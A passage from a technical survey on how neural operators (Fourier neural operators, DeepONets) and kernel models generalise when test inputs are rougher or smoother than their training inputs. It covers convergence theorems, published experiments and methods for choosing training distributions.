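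Two of those tests changed only the smoothness parameter $\nu$ of the wave speed, which was 1 in training. Lara Benitez and colleagues report that the FNOs had a mean error of 33% on rougher fields ($\nu=0.5$) and 55% on smoother ones ($\nu=3.5$), the reverse of the usual pattern. The likely reason is that all the fields covered the same range of speeds, so the smoother ones had larger regions of unusually high or low speed. Waves respond strongly to such regions but average over fine detail. To predict the error, we need to know which modes the operator responds to, and we can't learn that from a distance between input distributions.

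### Linear operators

For linear operators, de Hoop and colleagues proved convergence rates that depend on the operator's response to each mode. Suppose mode $k$ of the input has variance $k^{-v}$ in training and $k^{-u}$ in the test, and the training outputs contain noise of equal variance in every mode. The true operator multiplies mode $k$ by a gain of size $k^{-g}$, where the damping exponent $g$ is 2 for the Poisson equation, 0 for the identity and −2 for the second derivative.

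A rough calculation gives the rate:

1. With $N$ examples, the squared error in the estimated gain of mode $k$ is about $k^v/N$, up to a constant. High modes are weak in the training inputs, so noise hides their effect.
2. Estimating a gain is worthwhile only while this error is smaller than the squared gain, $k^{-2g}$. That holds up to about mode $K=N^{1/(v+2g)}$.
3. The model misses the gains above $K$. They contribute a squared test error of $\sum_{k>K}k^{-u-2g}$, which is proportional to $K^{-(u+2g-1)}$.

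If the test inputs are not much smoother than the training inputs ($u<v+1$), noise in the learned gains contributes an error of the same order. The squared error therefore falls as

$$N^{-(u+2g-1)/(v+2g)} .$$

With $v=9$, this formula gives the exponents quoted earlier for the second derivative, the identity and the inverse of the second derivative.

The rate is positive when $u+2g>1$, which is exactly the condition for the true test outputs to have finite average energy. The training outputs must have finite energy too. This condition doesn't depend on any distance between the sampling rules. Even a large shift to rougher inputs only makes the error fall more slowly, though it can fall much more slowly. The next table uses $v=4$ and $u=2$, the two spectra compared at the start, and shows how many times more examples are needed to cut the relative error to a tenth.

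| Correct gain | Tests like training | Rougher tests |
|---|---|---|
| $k^{-2}$ (Poisson solution) | 190 | 1,600 |
| $k^{-1}$ | 250 | 10,000 |
| $1$ (identity) | 460 | 100 million |

Damping matters much more on rougher test inputs. The identity needs about 2.4 times as large an increase in data as the Poisson equation when the test inputs are like the training inputs, and about 63,000 times as large an increase when they are rougher.

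The theory assumes that the learner already knows the operator's eigenfunctions and only has to estimate the gains. Without noise, one example with energy in every mode would be enough to determine every gain. De Hoop and colleagues also ran simulations in which the operator was not diagonal in the chosen modes, and the error followed the same trends.

### Extrapolation with nonlinear operators

In September 2026, Adcock and colleagues proved a related result for a large class of nonlinear operators. They number the modes $i=1,2,\dots$ by decreasing variance and assume the training coefficients are independent and uniformly distributed. Dividing each coefficient by its largest training value gives a coordinate $x_i$ between −1 and 1 for every training input.

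On rougher inputs, $x_i$ can lie anywhere between $-\omega_i$ and $\omega_i$. If the variances are $i^{-v}$ in training and $i^{-u}$ in the test, then

$$\omega_i=i^{(v-u)/2}.$$

If $v=4$ and $u=2$, then $\omega_i=i$, so the tenth coordinate can be ten times as large as any value in training. Predicting the output for a rough input therefore requires extrapolating in many coordinates at once.

No model can reliably extrapolate an arbitrary function, because the function may behave in any way outside the training range. But a holomorphic function equals a convergent power series around every point in some region of the complex plane, so its values on a short interval in that region determine its values throughout the region. For example, $1/(x+3)$ has a singularity at $x=-3$, and polynomials fitted to it on the interval from −1 to 1 also converge to the correct values outside that interval,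 as long as $|x|<3$.

Extrapolating with high-degree polynomials is unstable. A polynomial of degree 10 that stays between −1 and 1 on the training interval $[-1, 1]$ can reach 262,087 at $x=2$, whereas a straight line with the same bounds can reach only 2. Small errors in high-degree terms therefore become enormous outside the training range. A model can extrapolate reliably only if it needs few high-degree terms in the coordinates where test inputs go far beyond that range.

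This is where damping helps. If the output depends only weakly on high modes, low-degree terms are enough to describe that dependence. Adcock and colleagues express this with a sensitivity $b_i$ for each coordinate. Let $R_i\ge1$ be the distance to which we extend the operator in coordinate $i$. Their condition is that the operator remains holomorphic, with outputs of size at most 1, for every choice of distances that satisfies

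$$\sum_i b_i\,(R_i-1)\le\varepsilon .$$

Each unit of extension in coordinate $i$ uses $b_i$ of a total allowance $\varepsilon$, so the extension can be longer in coordinates with low sensitivity. Many operators from differential equations are holomorphic in this sense, including those for several types of diffusion and heat equation.

The proof replaces the additive Wasserstein penalty with a multiplicative one. For a class of models, let $\Delta$ be the largest possible ratio of how much two models differ on an allowed test input to their root-mean-square difference on training inputs. Then the test error is at most $\Delta$ times an in-distribution error, plus the error of the best approximation in the class. If the in-distribution error shrinks fast enough, the test error shrinks too.

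For a suitable set of $n$ polynomial terms, $\Delta$ is at most $\sqrt n$. The in-distribution error of the best approximation falls as $n^{1/2-1/p}$, where $p$ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for operators whose sensitivities fall faster. The product of $\Delta$ and this error therefore falls at least as fast as $n^{1-1/p}$. With $m$ training examples, the method can use about $m/L$ terms, where $L$ is roughly $(\log m)^4$. The largest error on any allowed test input is at most $(m/L)^{1-1/p}$, up to constants, noise and the error from representing the output with finitely many numbers.

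The theorem works only for a restricted class of models. If a mode is absent from training and the class includes FNOs that treat it differently, two of them could agree on all training inputs but disagree on rough ones, which would make $\Delta$ infinite. The theorem therefore does not cover Dong and Cheng's out-of-band shifts, which add energy in modes absent from training.

### How much roughness does the theorem allow?

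The allowed value of $p$ depends on both the sensitivities and the test range. Apart from a technical requirement on their ordering, the conditions are

$$\sum_i\big(b_i\,r_i\big)^p<\infty,\qquad \sum_i b_i\,(r_i-1)<\varepsilon,\qquad r_i=\Big(\omega_i+\sqrt{\omega_i^2-1}\Big)^{2/p-1}.$$

Suppose the sensitivities are $b_i=c\,i^{-a}$. For the power-law spectra above, the terms of the first sum then behave like

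$$i^{-pa+(2-p)(v-u)/2}.$$

The sum is finite if the exponent is below −1, which means

$$\frac1p<\frac{a+(v-u)/2}{1+v-u}.$$

Some $p$ below 1 satisfies this whenever

$$a>1+\frac{v-u}{2}.$$

If $c$ is also small enough to meet the second condition, the error falls almost as fast as $m^{-q}$, apart from logarithms, with

$$q=\frac{a-1-(v-u)/2}{1+v-u}.$$

For $v=4$ and $u=2$, the operator must have $a>2$, and $q=(a-2)/3$. On tests like the training inputs, the exponent is $a-1$.

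The exponent $a$ describes sensitivity to the rescaled coordinates, so it includes both the decay of the training spectrum and the operator's damping. For a linear operator with gain $i^{-g}$, it is $a=v/2+g$. Linear operators have no singularities, so the requirement that $c$ be small does not restrict them.

| Correct gain | $a$ when $v=4$ | $q$, tests like training | $q$, rougher tests ($u=2$) |
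|---|---|---|---|
| $i^{-2}$ (Poisson solution) | 4 | 3 | 2/3 |
| $i^{-1}$ | 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| $1$ (identity) | 2 | 1 | No guarantee |

For the Poisson equation, using ten times as many training examples reduces the bound by a factor of 1,000 on test inputs like those used in training, but only by a factor of 4.6 on rougher ones.

Substituting $a=v/2+g$ into the condition gives $g+u/2>1$. The training exponent $v$ cancels out and affects only the rate, so whether the theorem applies to a linear operator depends on the operator's damping and the roughness of the test inputs. This condition is stricter than de Hoop and colleagues' finite-energy condition, $g+u/2>1/2$, partly because Adcock and colleagues control the worst error on any allowed input rather than the average error.

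Strong damping removes the limit on roughness. If we know only that the test inputs have bounded size, $\omega_i$ can grow as $i^{v/2}$, and the condition becomes $a>1+v/2$. A linear operator meets this condition if $g>1$. If the inputs are constant apart from a fixed number of jumps, their coefficients fall at least as fast as $1/i$, so any damping with $g>0$ is enough.

If the test inputs instead fluctuate more strongly, with every input multiplied by the same factor $\omega$, all coordinates widen equally and the theorem gives the same rate as for inputs like those in training. This holds only when $\omega$ is below a threshold, which may be low for nonlinear operators. For example, if $p=1/2$ and the budget $\varepsilon$ is three times the sum of the sensitivities, the inputs can be only 11% stronger.

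The conditions are sufficient but probably not necessary. In a test with a function of 32 variables, the theory guaranteed convergence only for factors below 1.343, but a polynomial fit also converged at 1.6 and 1.8. When the range grew with $i$ as $\omega_i=i^\beta$, the guarantee ended at $\beta=0.562$, but the fit also converged at 0.6 and 0.8. These results are for one function, so the fit might still fail for others in the same class.

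### Tests with Fourier neural operators

Adcock and colleagues also trained ordinary FNOs to see whether more training data reduces their errors on rough inputs. For Darcy's equation, the permeability was the exponential of a Gaussian field with covariance $(-\Delta+9)^{-\alpha}$. They trained the FNOs on 10 to 1,280 examples with $\alpha=2$. On rougher fields, which have smaller $\alpha$, the error fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples. It fell more slowly as $\alpha$ approached 1, where the variance of a two-dimensional field becomes infinite.

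Two further tests used piecewise-constant permeabilities. In one, the permeability took only the values 2 and 0.5, and in the other, eight discs had random permeabilities between 0 and 0.75 on a background of 1. The error fell slowly in both. The disc test is not evidence about rougher inputs, because its FNOs trained on fields with $\alpha=1$. The spectrum of those fields falls more slowly than that of a field with sharp-edged discs, so by this measure the training inputs were rougher than the test inputs. The two-valued fields are a better test because the FNOs for that experiment trained at $\alpha=2$.

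For the Navier–Stokes equations, the FNOs predicted how a two-dimensional flow develops from its starting vorticity (local rate of rotation). They were trained on 150 to 4,800 examples with $\alpha=2.5$ and tested on smaller values of $\alpha$, which give rougher starting states. As the number of training examples grew, the error again fell at every level of roughness, but more slowly for rougher starting states. In two dimensions, the $i$th mode has a variance of about $i^{-\alpha}$, so for a shift from 2.5 to 1.5 the theorem would require $a>1.5$. Nobody has measured $a$ for this operator.

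Both experiments change the strength of the fluctuations as well as their roughness. In the Navier–Stokes setup, lowering $\alpha$ from 2.5 to 1.5 with the other parameters fixed multiplies the variance of the lowest non-constant modes by about 96. For Darcy's equation, lowering $\alpha$ from 2 to 1.5 triples the variance of the constant mode of the underlying Gaussian field. This makes the continued fall in error more impressive, but it also means we cannot attribute the slower rates to roughness alone.

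In the Navier–Stokes tests, the squared errors were far smaller than the $W_2$ distances between the sampling rules. Adcock and colleagues take this as evidence that the standard bound is inadequate, but the errors are relative and the distances are absolute, so the two are not directly comparable. A full bound would also include Lipschitz constants. The errors kept falling while the distances stayed fixed, which is better evidence that the bound is inadequate.

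The FNO results appear only in graphs, but similar tests with ordinary networks suggest how slowly the error can fall. One network learned a six-variable model of an electronic circuit. With $m$ training examples, its error fell as $m^{-0.40}$ inside the training range and as $m^{-0.19}$ when the test range was 30% wider in every variable. At those rates, going from 10 to 1,280 examples cuts the error about sevenfold inside the training range but only 2.5-fold on the wider range. A tenfold cut would take about 320 times as many examples inside the training range and about 180,000 times as many on the wider one.

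### Gaps between the theorem and practice

Each network in the theorem converts the input into the scaled coordinates and then applies a hand-built tanh network that approximates polynomials. Only the last layer's weights can be trained freely, and the hidden layers' weights must come from a preset list of values. The theorem shows that some such network can extrapolate well after training on smooth inputs, but it does not cover FNOs or DeepONets, which are built differently.

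The theorem also requires bounded coefficients, whereas the usual training inputs have Gaussian coefficients, which can be arbitrarily large. Adcock and colleagues used Gaussian or log-normal fields in their own FNO experiments, so the theorem does not strictly cover those either. They list the extension to Gaussian inputs as an open problem.

Building the network also requires estimating the range $\omega_i$ of the test coordinates in advance. The FNOs' errors fell even without such an estimate, which the theorem cannot explain.

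The theorem also assumes that the network minimises the training loss, but with spectral bias, training may stop before it reaches that minimum. In the proof, a root-mean-square training error of $\tau$ above the minimum can add an error of order $\sqrt n\,\tau$ on the test inputs, where $n$ is again the number of polynomial terms. In the 100-mode Poisson example, the error on white inputs came entirely from stopping early, so more smooth examples would not have reduced it.

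### Why models still fail

A proof that the error tends to zero is consistent with the large errors in earlier experiments, most of which used a single training-set size. The proof allows the error to fall very slowly, and its guarantee applies only to large datasets. The method uses at most $m/L$ polynomial terms, so it can't fit anything unless this ratio is at least 1. With natural logarithms, the ratio is about 0.5 for 1,280 examples and 0.9 for 4,800, the largest training sets in the two FNO experiments. Even with a million examples, it is only 27.

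Some of the failures also involve operators with little or no damping. For the wave equation with constant speed, $g=0$ and the condition becomes $u>2$. A starting state with a kink ($u=4$) meets it, but one with a jump ($u=2$) does not. The condition also assumes that every mode in the test inputs appeared in training, which was barely true in Xie and Luo's wave experiment.

For nonlinear operators, high sensitivity or a nearby singularity can quickly use up the budget $\varepsilon$. An operator can damp high modes as fast as the theorem requires and still fail the condition because $c$ is too large. Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that holomorphy is a strong assumption and that some problems in scientific computing do not satisfy it.

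## Which matters more, the training rule or its mismatch with the test rule?

Some training rules make a model inaccurate on almost any test, while others do harm only because they differ from the test rule. To separate these effects, we can arrange the errors in a grid with a row for each training rule and a column for each test rule. If the errors are lower across a whole row, the training rule itself has an effect. Mismatch has an effect if the lowest error in each column comes from the model trained with that column's rule.

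A fair comparison between models uses a single column, or test rule, because some test rules are harder for every model. The scattering model in *Inverse Born series based neural operators* did better on smoother fields than on fields like its training data, but a model trained on the smoother fields might have done even better on them. Most experiments described so far, including those by Nie and colleagues and the one in *Phase-Field DeepONet*, have only one row, or training rule, for each equation.

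The baseline for measuring the effect of a mismatch should be the test error when the training and test rules match, not the training error, because a model can overfit even when the rules match. In one of Nie and colleagues' experiments, with $l=0.2$ in both training and testing, Prob-DeepONet's error rose from 0.10% on the training set to 1.29% on new inputs. The two-step model's error rose only from 0.37% to 0.60%.

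### A two-by-two grid for the Poisson equation

We can compare every combination of training and test rule in the 100-mode Poisson example, where the correct gains are $k^{-2}$. Each gain error still decays at a rate equal to the mode's training variance. The smooth training variances, $k^{-4}$, sum to 1.0823. We give the white training rule the same total, so each mode has variance 0.010823. A white rule with variance 1 in every mode would have 92 times as much energy, and the model would learn faster for that reason alone.

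After training for time $t$, the share of the mode $k$ gain that is still missing is

$$e^{-t/k^4}\ \text{(smooth training)},\qquad e^{-0.010823\,t}\ \text{(white training)}.$$

White training leaves the same share missing in every mode, so that share is also the relative error on any test.

| Training time | Training rule | Smooth tests | White tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Smooth | 0.47% | 7.3% |
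| 100 | White | 34% | 34% |
| 400 | Smooth | 0.14% | 4.3% |
| 400 | White | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | Smooth | 0.062% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | White | 0.002% | 0.002% |

Whether it is best to match the training rule to the test rule depends on the training budget. At $t=100$, smooth training does better on both smooth and white tests. Even on white tests, mode 1 holds 92% of the true solution's energy, and the smooth rule puts 92% of its variance into that mode, compared with 1% for the white rule. At $t=1000$, white training does better on both, because a model trained on smooth inputs still has not learned most of the gains. Each rule does better on its own kind of test only between about $t=280$ and $t=650$.

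Mismatch has some effect at every budget. At $t=100$, the smooth-trained model's error is 15 times higher on white tests than on smooth ones, while the white-trained model's error is the same on both. But training on the matching white rule instead of the smooth one would make the error on white tests almost five times larger.

Fluctuation strength affects this model's errors only through the training rule. Doubling the amplitude of the training inputs quadruples every variance, which is equivalent to training four times as long, so the errors at $t=100$ would become those the table lists for $t=400$. Doubling the amplitude of the test inputs doesn't change the errors because the model is linear.

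The comparison assumes that both models use the same small step size. The largest variance in the smooth rule is 92 times that in the white rule, so white training would remain stable with steps 92 times as large. If we set the step size to the reciprocal of the white rule's largest variance, white training would learn all 100 gains in one step. The advantage of smooth training at $t=100$ therefore depends on using the same step size for both rules.

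### The best rule for this example

Neither of the two rules is the best available. Suppose we can choose any training variances $s_k$ with the same total. Let $w_k$ be the energy of mode $k$ in the true test output, which is the test variance times the squared gain. The squared test error is then

$$\sum_k w_k\,e^{-2s_kt}.$$

Minimising this sum with the total of the $s_k$ held fixed gives

$$s_k=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{2t}\ln\frac{w_k}{c}\right),$$

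where the constant $c$ makes the variances add up to the required total. For white tests at $t=100$, the result is $s_k=0.02\ln(57.1/k)$ up to mode 57 and zero above it. Mode 1 gets a variance of 0.081 and mode 10 gets 0.035, so this spectrum falls much more slowly than $k^{-4}$.

This rule gives an error of 0.25% on white tests and 0.03% on smooth ones. Both errors are lower than with either earlier rule, and the error on white tests is 29 times lower than with smooth training. At this budget, choosing a good training rule matters far more than matching the test rule.

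The formula depends on the test rule only through the spectrum of the true *output*. If the target is the identity map and the tests are white, all $w_k$ are equal and the white rule is best at every budget. For the Poisson equation, the best rule for white tests is not white because the equation damps the high modes. Finding the best rule requires knowing the gains, and if they are known, there is no need to train a model.

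### Published grids are incomplete

Evidence from neural operators is thin. Few experiments vary both rules, and some of the most relevant ones are several years old.

*Operator learning for predicting multiscale bubble growth dynamics* (2020) comes close to a grid. Its DeepONets predict a bubble's radius from the surrounding pressure. The training pressures came from random fields with one of four sets of length scales:

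- 0.2 only
- 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2
- 0.07, 0.1 and 0.15
- 0.07, 0.15 and 0.9

The test length scales ranged from 0.07 to 0.9, and errors were highest at the short ones. With the same training time and settings, a better choice of training length scales reduced the errors substantially, and the set covering the full range reduced them more evenly. Adding length scales changes the training rule and also brings it closer to more of the test rules, so the experiment supports broad training sets but can't separate the two effects.

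*Reliable extrapolation of deep neural operators informed by physics or sparse observations* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considered DeepONets across length scales. According to *A Mathematical Guide to Operator Learning* (2023), these models also lost accuracy on rougher inputs but could handle smoother ones. If this holds in general, training on the rougher of two rules is safer because the resulting model can handle both.

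Experiments that use the same rule for training and testing fill only the diagonal of the grid. *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* (2026) compares fast approximate models at several levels of input smoothness. For every type of model, the error fell faster with more training data when the inputs were smoother. The polynomial models benefited more than the neural operators at the two smoother levels, 2.0 and 3.0. Errors in matched cells can therefore differ greatly, so a comparison with a matched cell from another column can be misleading.

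*Physics-informed deep operator network for traffic state estimation* (2025) compares Gaussian random fields with random sums of Chebyshev polynomials as inputs. With 10 training functions, the test errors were 1.93 metres per second for the random fields and 2.26 for the polynomials. With 100 functions, they were 1.64 and 1.45. The paper does not test a model trained on one type of input on the other type. The comparison also gives little evidence about roughness, because the inputs are arbitrary functions unrelated to the traffic and the correct output is the same for all of them. The model only has to learn to ignore its input.

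### Four training bands in impedance tomography

Guerra and colleagues report a more informative partial grid. Electrical impedance tomography is the practical form of the Calderón problem, with voltages and currents as the boundary measurements. The applied voltages were waves of the form

$$\cos\!\big(\omega(x_1\cos\theta+x_2\sin\theta)\big)$$

in 100 directions $\theta$. The researchers trained four models, each on a narrow band of frequencies $\omega$ and 4,096 examples. They tested each one on its own band and on a much wider band. The table gives relative errors in the L1 norm, which averages absolute values.

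| Training band | Tests on the same band | Tests from $0.5\pi$ to $7\pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5\pi$ to $\pi$ | 3.4% | 79.6% |
| $3.5\pi$ to $4\pi$ | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| $5\pi$ to $5.5\pi$ | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| $6.5\pi$ to $7\pi$ | 1.7% | 13.2% |

The last column compares all four training rules on the same wide-band tests. Each training band covers one thirteenth of the wide band, so none matches it. The lowest and highest bands are equally far from the wide band, with a Wasserstein distance of $3\pi$ between the frequencies in both cases, but the error is six times larger after training on the lowest band. This difference comes from which frequencies the model saw in training, not from their distance from the test frequencies.

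The second band lies at the centre of the wide band and is the closest to it, but the model trained on the third band had a slightly lower error, by 1.2 percentage points. With one trained model per band, that gap could be chance. The second model did no worse on the wide band than on its own, so the mismatch did not measurably raise its error. For the other three models, the error rose by factors of about 23, 3 and 8.

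A fifth row, for a model trained on the whole wide band, would show how much accuracy could be recovered by matching the training rule to the test rule. Guerra and colleagues call that a reasonable choice but assume for this experiment that only narrow bands are available. The distance between frequencies is only a rough measure of mismatch, because it differs from the distance between boundary functions.

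The model's inputs also affect how much error a mismatch causes. These four models received both the voltages and the currents, while an earlier design, the neural inverse operator, receives only the currents. When Guerra and colleagues trained both designs on the third band and tested them on the wide one, the model with both inputs had about half the error of the neural inverse operator.

### Rates for linear operators with noisy data

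For linear operators, the convergence rates of de Hoop and colleagues give a theoretical grid. For the Poisson equation, the squared error falls as $N^{-r}$, where $r$ can't exceed 1 and takes the following values.

| Training variance | Tests with $k^{-4}$ | Tests with $k^{-2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $k^{-4}$ | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| $k^{-2}$ | 1 | 0.833 |

The rougher training rule has the larger exponent in both columns because noise hides less of the high modes' effect. With enough data, it gives lower error than the matched rule even on smooth tests. The exponents don't determine which rule is better on small datasets, where constant factors can reverse the order.

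### When examples are scarce

In kernel regression, the best training distribution for a small dataset can differ from the test distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* shows this with images of handwritten eights and nines. The test distribution gave every image equal probability, while an algorithm chose the training probabilities by gradient descent on the expected test error, calculated from the paper's formula.

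For 30 training examples, the best probabilities favoured typical digits, close to the centre of their class. They gave a lower test error than equal probabilities, which matched the test rule. The best probabilities for larger datasets were closer to equal, and those that worked best for a small dataset could do worse than others on a larger one. Experiments with networks 2,000 units wide agreed with the theory.

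The paper's linear example shows why. Suppose the inputs vary equally in $D$ independent directions during testing but only in the first $M$ during training. The target is a linear function, and $B_M$ is the share of its squared coefficients in those $M$ directions. Without noise or regularisation, and with $P\le M$ examples, the expected squared error relative to the target's variance is

$$\left(1-\frac PM\right)B_M+(1-B_M).$$

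The examples determine the target along $P$ random directions. On average, these directions capture a fraction $P/M$ of the part of the target that training can reveal. A smaller $M$ raises this fraction but leaves more of the target outside that part.

In the paper's experiment, the inputs have 120 directions and the target depends on 60 of them. The first 40 hold about 99.5% of its squared coefficients. With 40 examples, the formula gives these squared errors:

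- 67% for training in all 120 directions, the matched rule
- 33% for training in the 60 directions that matter
- 0.5% for training in only the strongest 40

With 60 examples, the last two switch places, because training in 60 directions recovers the target exactly, while training in 40 still misses 0.5%.

The same calculation applies to a dense matrix that learns the Poisson equation, because each row of the matrix is a linear regression. Suppose there are 100 modes, the test inputs are white and the training set has 10 examples. Training on white inputs, which matches the test rule, leaves 90% of the squared error, or a relative error of 95%. Training on only the first ten modes gives a relative error of 1.6%. With 100 examples, matched training recovers the gain of every mode, while the error from training on ten modes stays at 1.6%.

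Noise would change these results. An unregularised fit is most sensitive to noise when the number of examples equals the number of training directions, as it does in the ten-mode case. Using fewer directions moves this peak in error to a smaller dataset, and suitable regularisation removes it. The method also requires the exact test distribution, which researchers may not know before training.

### When rougher training inputs stop helping

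Wang, Lu and Yu (2026), in *When Rough Data Helps*, ask whether training inputs can be too rough. They consider operators of the form

$$b(x)=\int\varphi(s)\,g[u](x,s)\,ds,$$

where $u$ is the input, $b$ is the output, and $g$ is known. The task is to recover the unknown function $\varphi$ from noisy examples. In the simplest case $g[u](x,s)=u(x-s)$, so the operator is a convolution.

A convolution multiplies each mode of the input by the corresponding Fourier coefficient of $\varphi$, so these coefficients are the operator's gains. The squared error in $\varphi$ weights all gain errors equally and, up to a constant, equals the expected error on white test inputs. So although the paper doesn't test shifted inputs, its convolution results fill the grid's column for white test inputs.

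The training inputs have variance $k^{-\gamma}$ in mode $k$. A parameter $\beta$ describes the smoothness of $\varphi$, with larger values for smoother functions. Wang and colleagues estimate $\varphi$ by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on its squared size. As the noise level $\sigma$ goes to zero, and with the best penalty strength, the squared error is at most of order $\sigma^p$, where

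$$p=\begin{cases}\dfrac{4\beta}{2\beta+\gamma+1}, & \gamma>\beta,\\[2ex]\dfrac{4}{3+1/\gamma}, & \gamma<\beta.\end{cases}$$

The exponent is largest at $\gamma=\beta$. Making the training inputs rougher improves the rate until $\gamma$ reaches $\beta$ and worsens it afterwards. For $\beta=2$, the table shows how much a tenfold reduction in noise lowers the bound.

| Training variance | $p$ | Reduction in squared error |
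|---|---|---|
| $k^{-1.2}$ | 1.04 | 11 times |
| $k^{-2}$ | 1.14 | 14 times |
| $k^{-4}$ | 0.89 | 7.7 times |
| $k^{-10}$ | 0.53 | 3.4 times |

The penalty for inputs that are too rough is small. The theorem requires $\gamma>1$ for ridge regression, so $p$ never falls below 1 for these inputs. For inputs that are too smooth, $p$ falls towards zero.

The threshold also depends on the estimator. Below it, extra smoothness in $\varphi$ no longer helps ridge regression, while rougher inputs let in more noise. Wang and colleagues also consider penalties that adapt to the data, with adaptation strength $s$. These move the threshold to $\gamma=\beta/(s+1)$, so a more adaptive method can benefit from rougher inputs. Above the threshold, the rate matches de Hoop and colleagues' formula for white tests, with $\sigma^2$ in place of $1/N$.

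The fastest rate does not always give the smallest error at a realistic noise level. In convolution experiments with $\beta=3.5$ and 100 training examples, the theory predicts the fastest rate for ridge regression at a variance of $k^{-3.5}$, but the smallest error was near $k^{-6}$. For the adaptive penalty, the predicted fastest rate was at about $k^{-1.75}$ and the smallest error was at about $k^{-3.5}$. Constant factors also depend on roughness, and they matter until the noise is very small.

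These experiments used a function $\varphi$ built from the same modes as the operator. When Wang and colleagues chose $\varphi$ independently of the data, the threshold was no longer clear, and rougher inputs generally gave smaller errors over the tested range. For an operator that compares the input at $x$ with its values on either side, the error was about 100 times larger with the smoothest inputs than with the roughest.

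They also represented $\varphi$ by a ReLU network with four hidden layers and trained it on 100 examples. Rougher training inputs again gave lower errors at noise levels of 5%, 10% and 50%, and very smooth ones sharply reduced accuracy. The evidence that rough training inputs help is therefore broader than the evidence for the threshold. This network learned only $\varphi$, with the rest of the operator built in, so the result may not carry over to an FNO or a DeepONet.

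### Choosing the training rule by optimisation

Guerra and colleagues optimise the training rule. They choose one or more test rules, then look for the training rule whose fitted model has the smallest average squared error on them. When there are several test rules, this average is the error on their mixture.

Their first algorithm applies to kernel regression and works directly on the test error. Each round has four steps:

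1. Draw inputs from the current training rule and compute the correct outputs.
2. Fit the model $\hat G$ to these examples.
3. Calculate how a small change in the training rule would change the fitted model's test error.
4. Change the rule's parameters in the direction that lowers the test error.

The third step uses an auxiliary function $\lambda$. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the training and test densities, $G^*$ the true function and $\kappa$ the regression kernel. Then $\lambda$ solves

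$$\int\kappa(\cdot,u)\lambda(u)p(u)\,du=\int\kappa(\cdot,u)\big(G^*(u)-\hat G(u)\big)p'(u)\,du,$$

and the derivative of half the test error with respect to the training probability at $u$ is $(\hat G(u)-G^*(u))\lambda(u)$. If we ignore the requirement that $\lambda$ belong to the kernel's function space, one solution is $\lambda=(p'/p)(G^*-\hat G)$. The derivative then becomes

$$-\frac{p'(u)}{p(u)}\big(G^*(u)-\hat G(u)\big)^2 .$$

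The algorithm therefore moves training probability towards inputs that the model gets wrong and that are more common in the tests than in training. It stalls if the model fits its training examples perfectly, because the errors used to calculate the derivative are then zero. Guerra and colleagues suggest calculating the derivative on separate examples.

They tested the algorithm on standard functions of two to eight variables. The test rules were ten Gaussians with random means and covariances. The training rule was a Gaussian with a fixed mean, and the algorithm optimised its covariance, starting from variance 1 in every direction. The table gives relative errors after training on 16,384 examples.

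| Function | Variables | Initial rule | Optimised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami | 3 | 98.0% | 87.2% |
| Sobol G | 2 | 68.8% | 1.6% |
| Friedman-1 | 5 | 75.4% | 14.4% |
| Friedman-1 | 8 | 91.9% | 44.2% |
| Friedman-2 | 4 | 89.2% | 10.4% |
| Friedman-2 | 5 | 90.2% | 32.0% |

The improvements are large, but much of the gain may come from widening the training inputs to cover the tests. With five variables, the test mixture has an expected variance of about 7 in each direction, compared with 1 for the initial training rule. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the test mixture itself, which would make the training and test rules match.

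Finding the rule also requires data. At 250 function evaluations per step, 50 steps use 12,500, almost as many as the final training set. Guerra and colleagues report that the gains were smaller once they counted these evaluations.

Their second algorithm works with any model, including neural operators. It minimises an upper bound on the test error, made up of the in-distribution error and a penalty based on the Wasserstein distance from the training rule to the test rules. The algorithm alternates between training the model on the current rule and changing the rule to lower the bound while the model stays fixed. If each step finds its minimum, the bound never increases, although the actual test error still can.

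The first algorithm favours training inputs on which the model is wrong, whereas the second lowers the in-distribution error of a fixed model, which favours inputs on which the model is already accurate. In the second algorithm, only the Wasserstein penalty pulls the training rule towards the tests.

Guerra and colleagues applied the second algorithm to a linear problem from impedance tomography, predicting the boundary voltage from the boundary current for a fixed conductivity. The training currents were

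$$10\sin\!\big(\omega(t-\tfrac12)\big)$$

plus a small random field, where $t$ is the position along the boundary. The algorithm could change only $\omega$. Averaged over 80 runs of a DeepONet with 500 training examples, the test error fell clearly within ten iterations.

This is mainly evidence that correcting a large mismatch helps. The frequency started at $8\pi$, while all 64 test rules had frequencies between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. At the start, the fixed sine wave also accounted for about 99.8% of the energy in the training inputs, so the 500 training functions were almost identical. The experiment hardly tests the roughness of the random part, which the algorithm could not change.

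For Darcy's equation, the second algorithm adjusted the distribution of the conductivity. Error maps for an example field show that predictions improved over the iterations, but they don't measure the method's average benefit.

### Conditions under which each effect dominates

Mismatch matters most when the operator preserves high modes. For the identity map with the same two training rules and 100 modes, smooth training gives an error at $t=100$ of 7.3% on smooth tests and 98% on white ones, while white training gives 34% on both. Training on the matching rule gives the lower error on both kinds of test from the start of training until about $t=280$. For the Poisson equation, which strongly damps high modes, this happens only between about $t=280$ and $t=650$.

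Mismatch also dominates when the training rule leaves out modes that contribute noticeably to the test output. In the ten-mode Poisson example, no amount of data brings the error below 1.6%, because the training data contain no information about the other 90 gains. For the identity map, leaving out the same modes would give an error of at least 95% on white test inputs.

If the operator damps high modes, the training rule matters more than its mismatch with the test rule at both small and large training budgets. With few examples or a short training run, a rule that concentrates on the modes with most of the output's energy can perform best on both smooth and rough tests. With a large budget, a rule that gives every relevant mode enough energy can perform best on both. Noise raises the budget needed for broad training, because spreading a fixed amount of energy over more modes leaves less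 in each.

If the operator damps high modes strongly enough, a large training set can make both effects small, as in Adcock and colleagues' theorem. A rougher training rule may still reach a given accuracy with fewer examples.

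## How can the failure be predicted and reduced?

Users of a trained model often can't change its training inputs, but they can still compare a new input with the training inputs and check whether the prediction satisfies the equation. Neither check requires the true solution. If the model fails, training it further on the same inputs helps only if those inputs contained the relevant modes.

### Comparing the input's spectrum with the training spectrum

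Suppose the training inputs have mean zero and variance $\sigma_k^2$ in mode $k$. For a new input with coefficients $a_k$, compute

$$z_k=\frac{a_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

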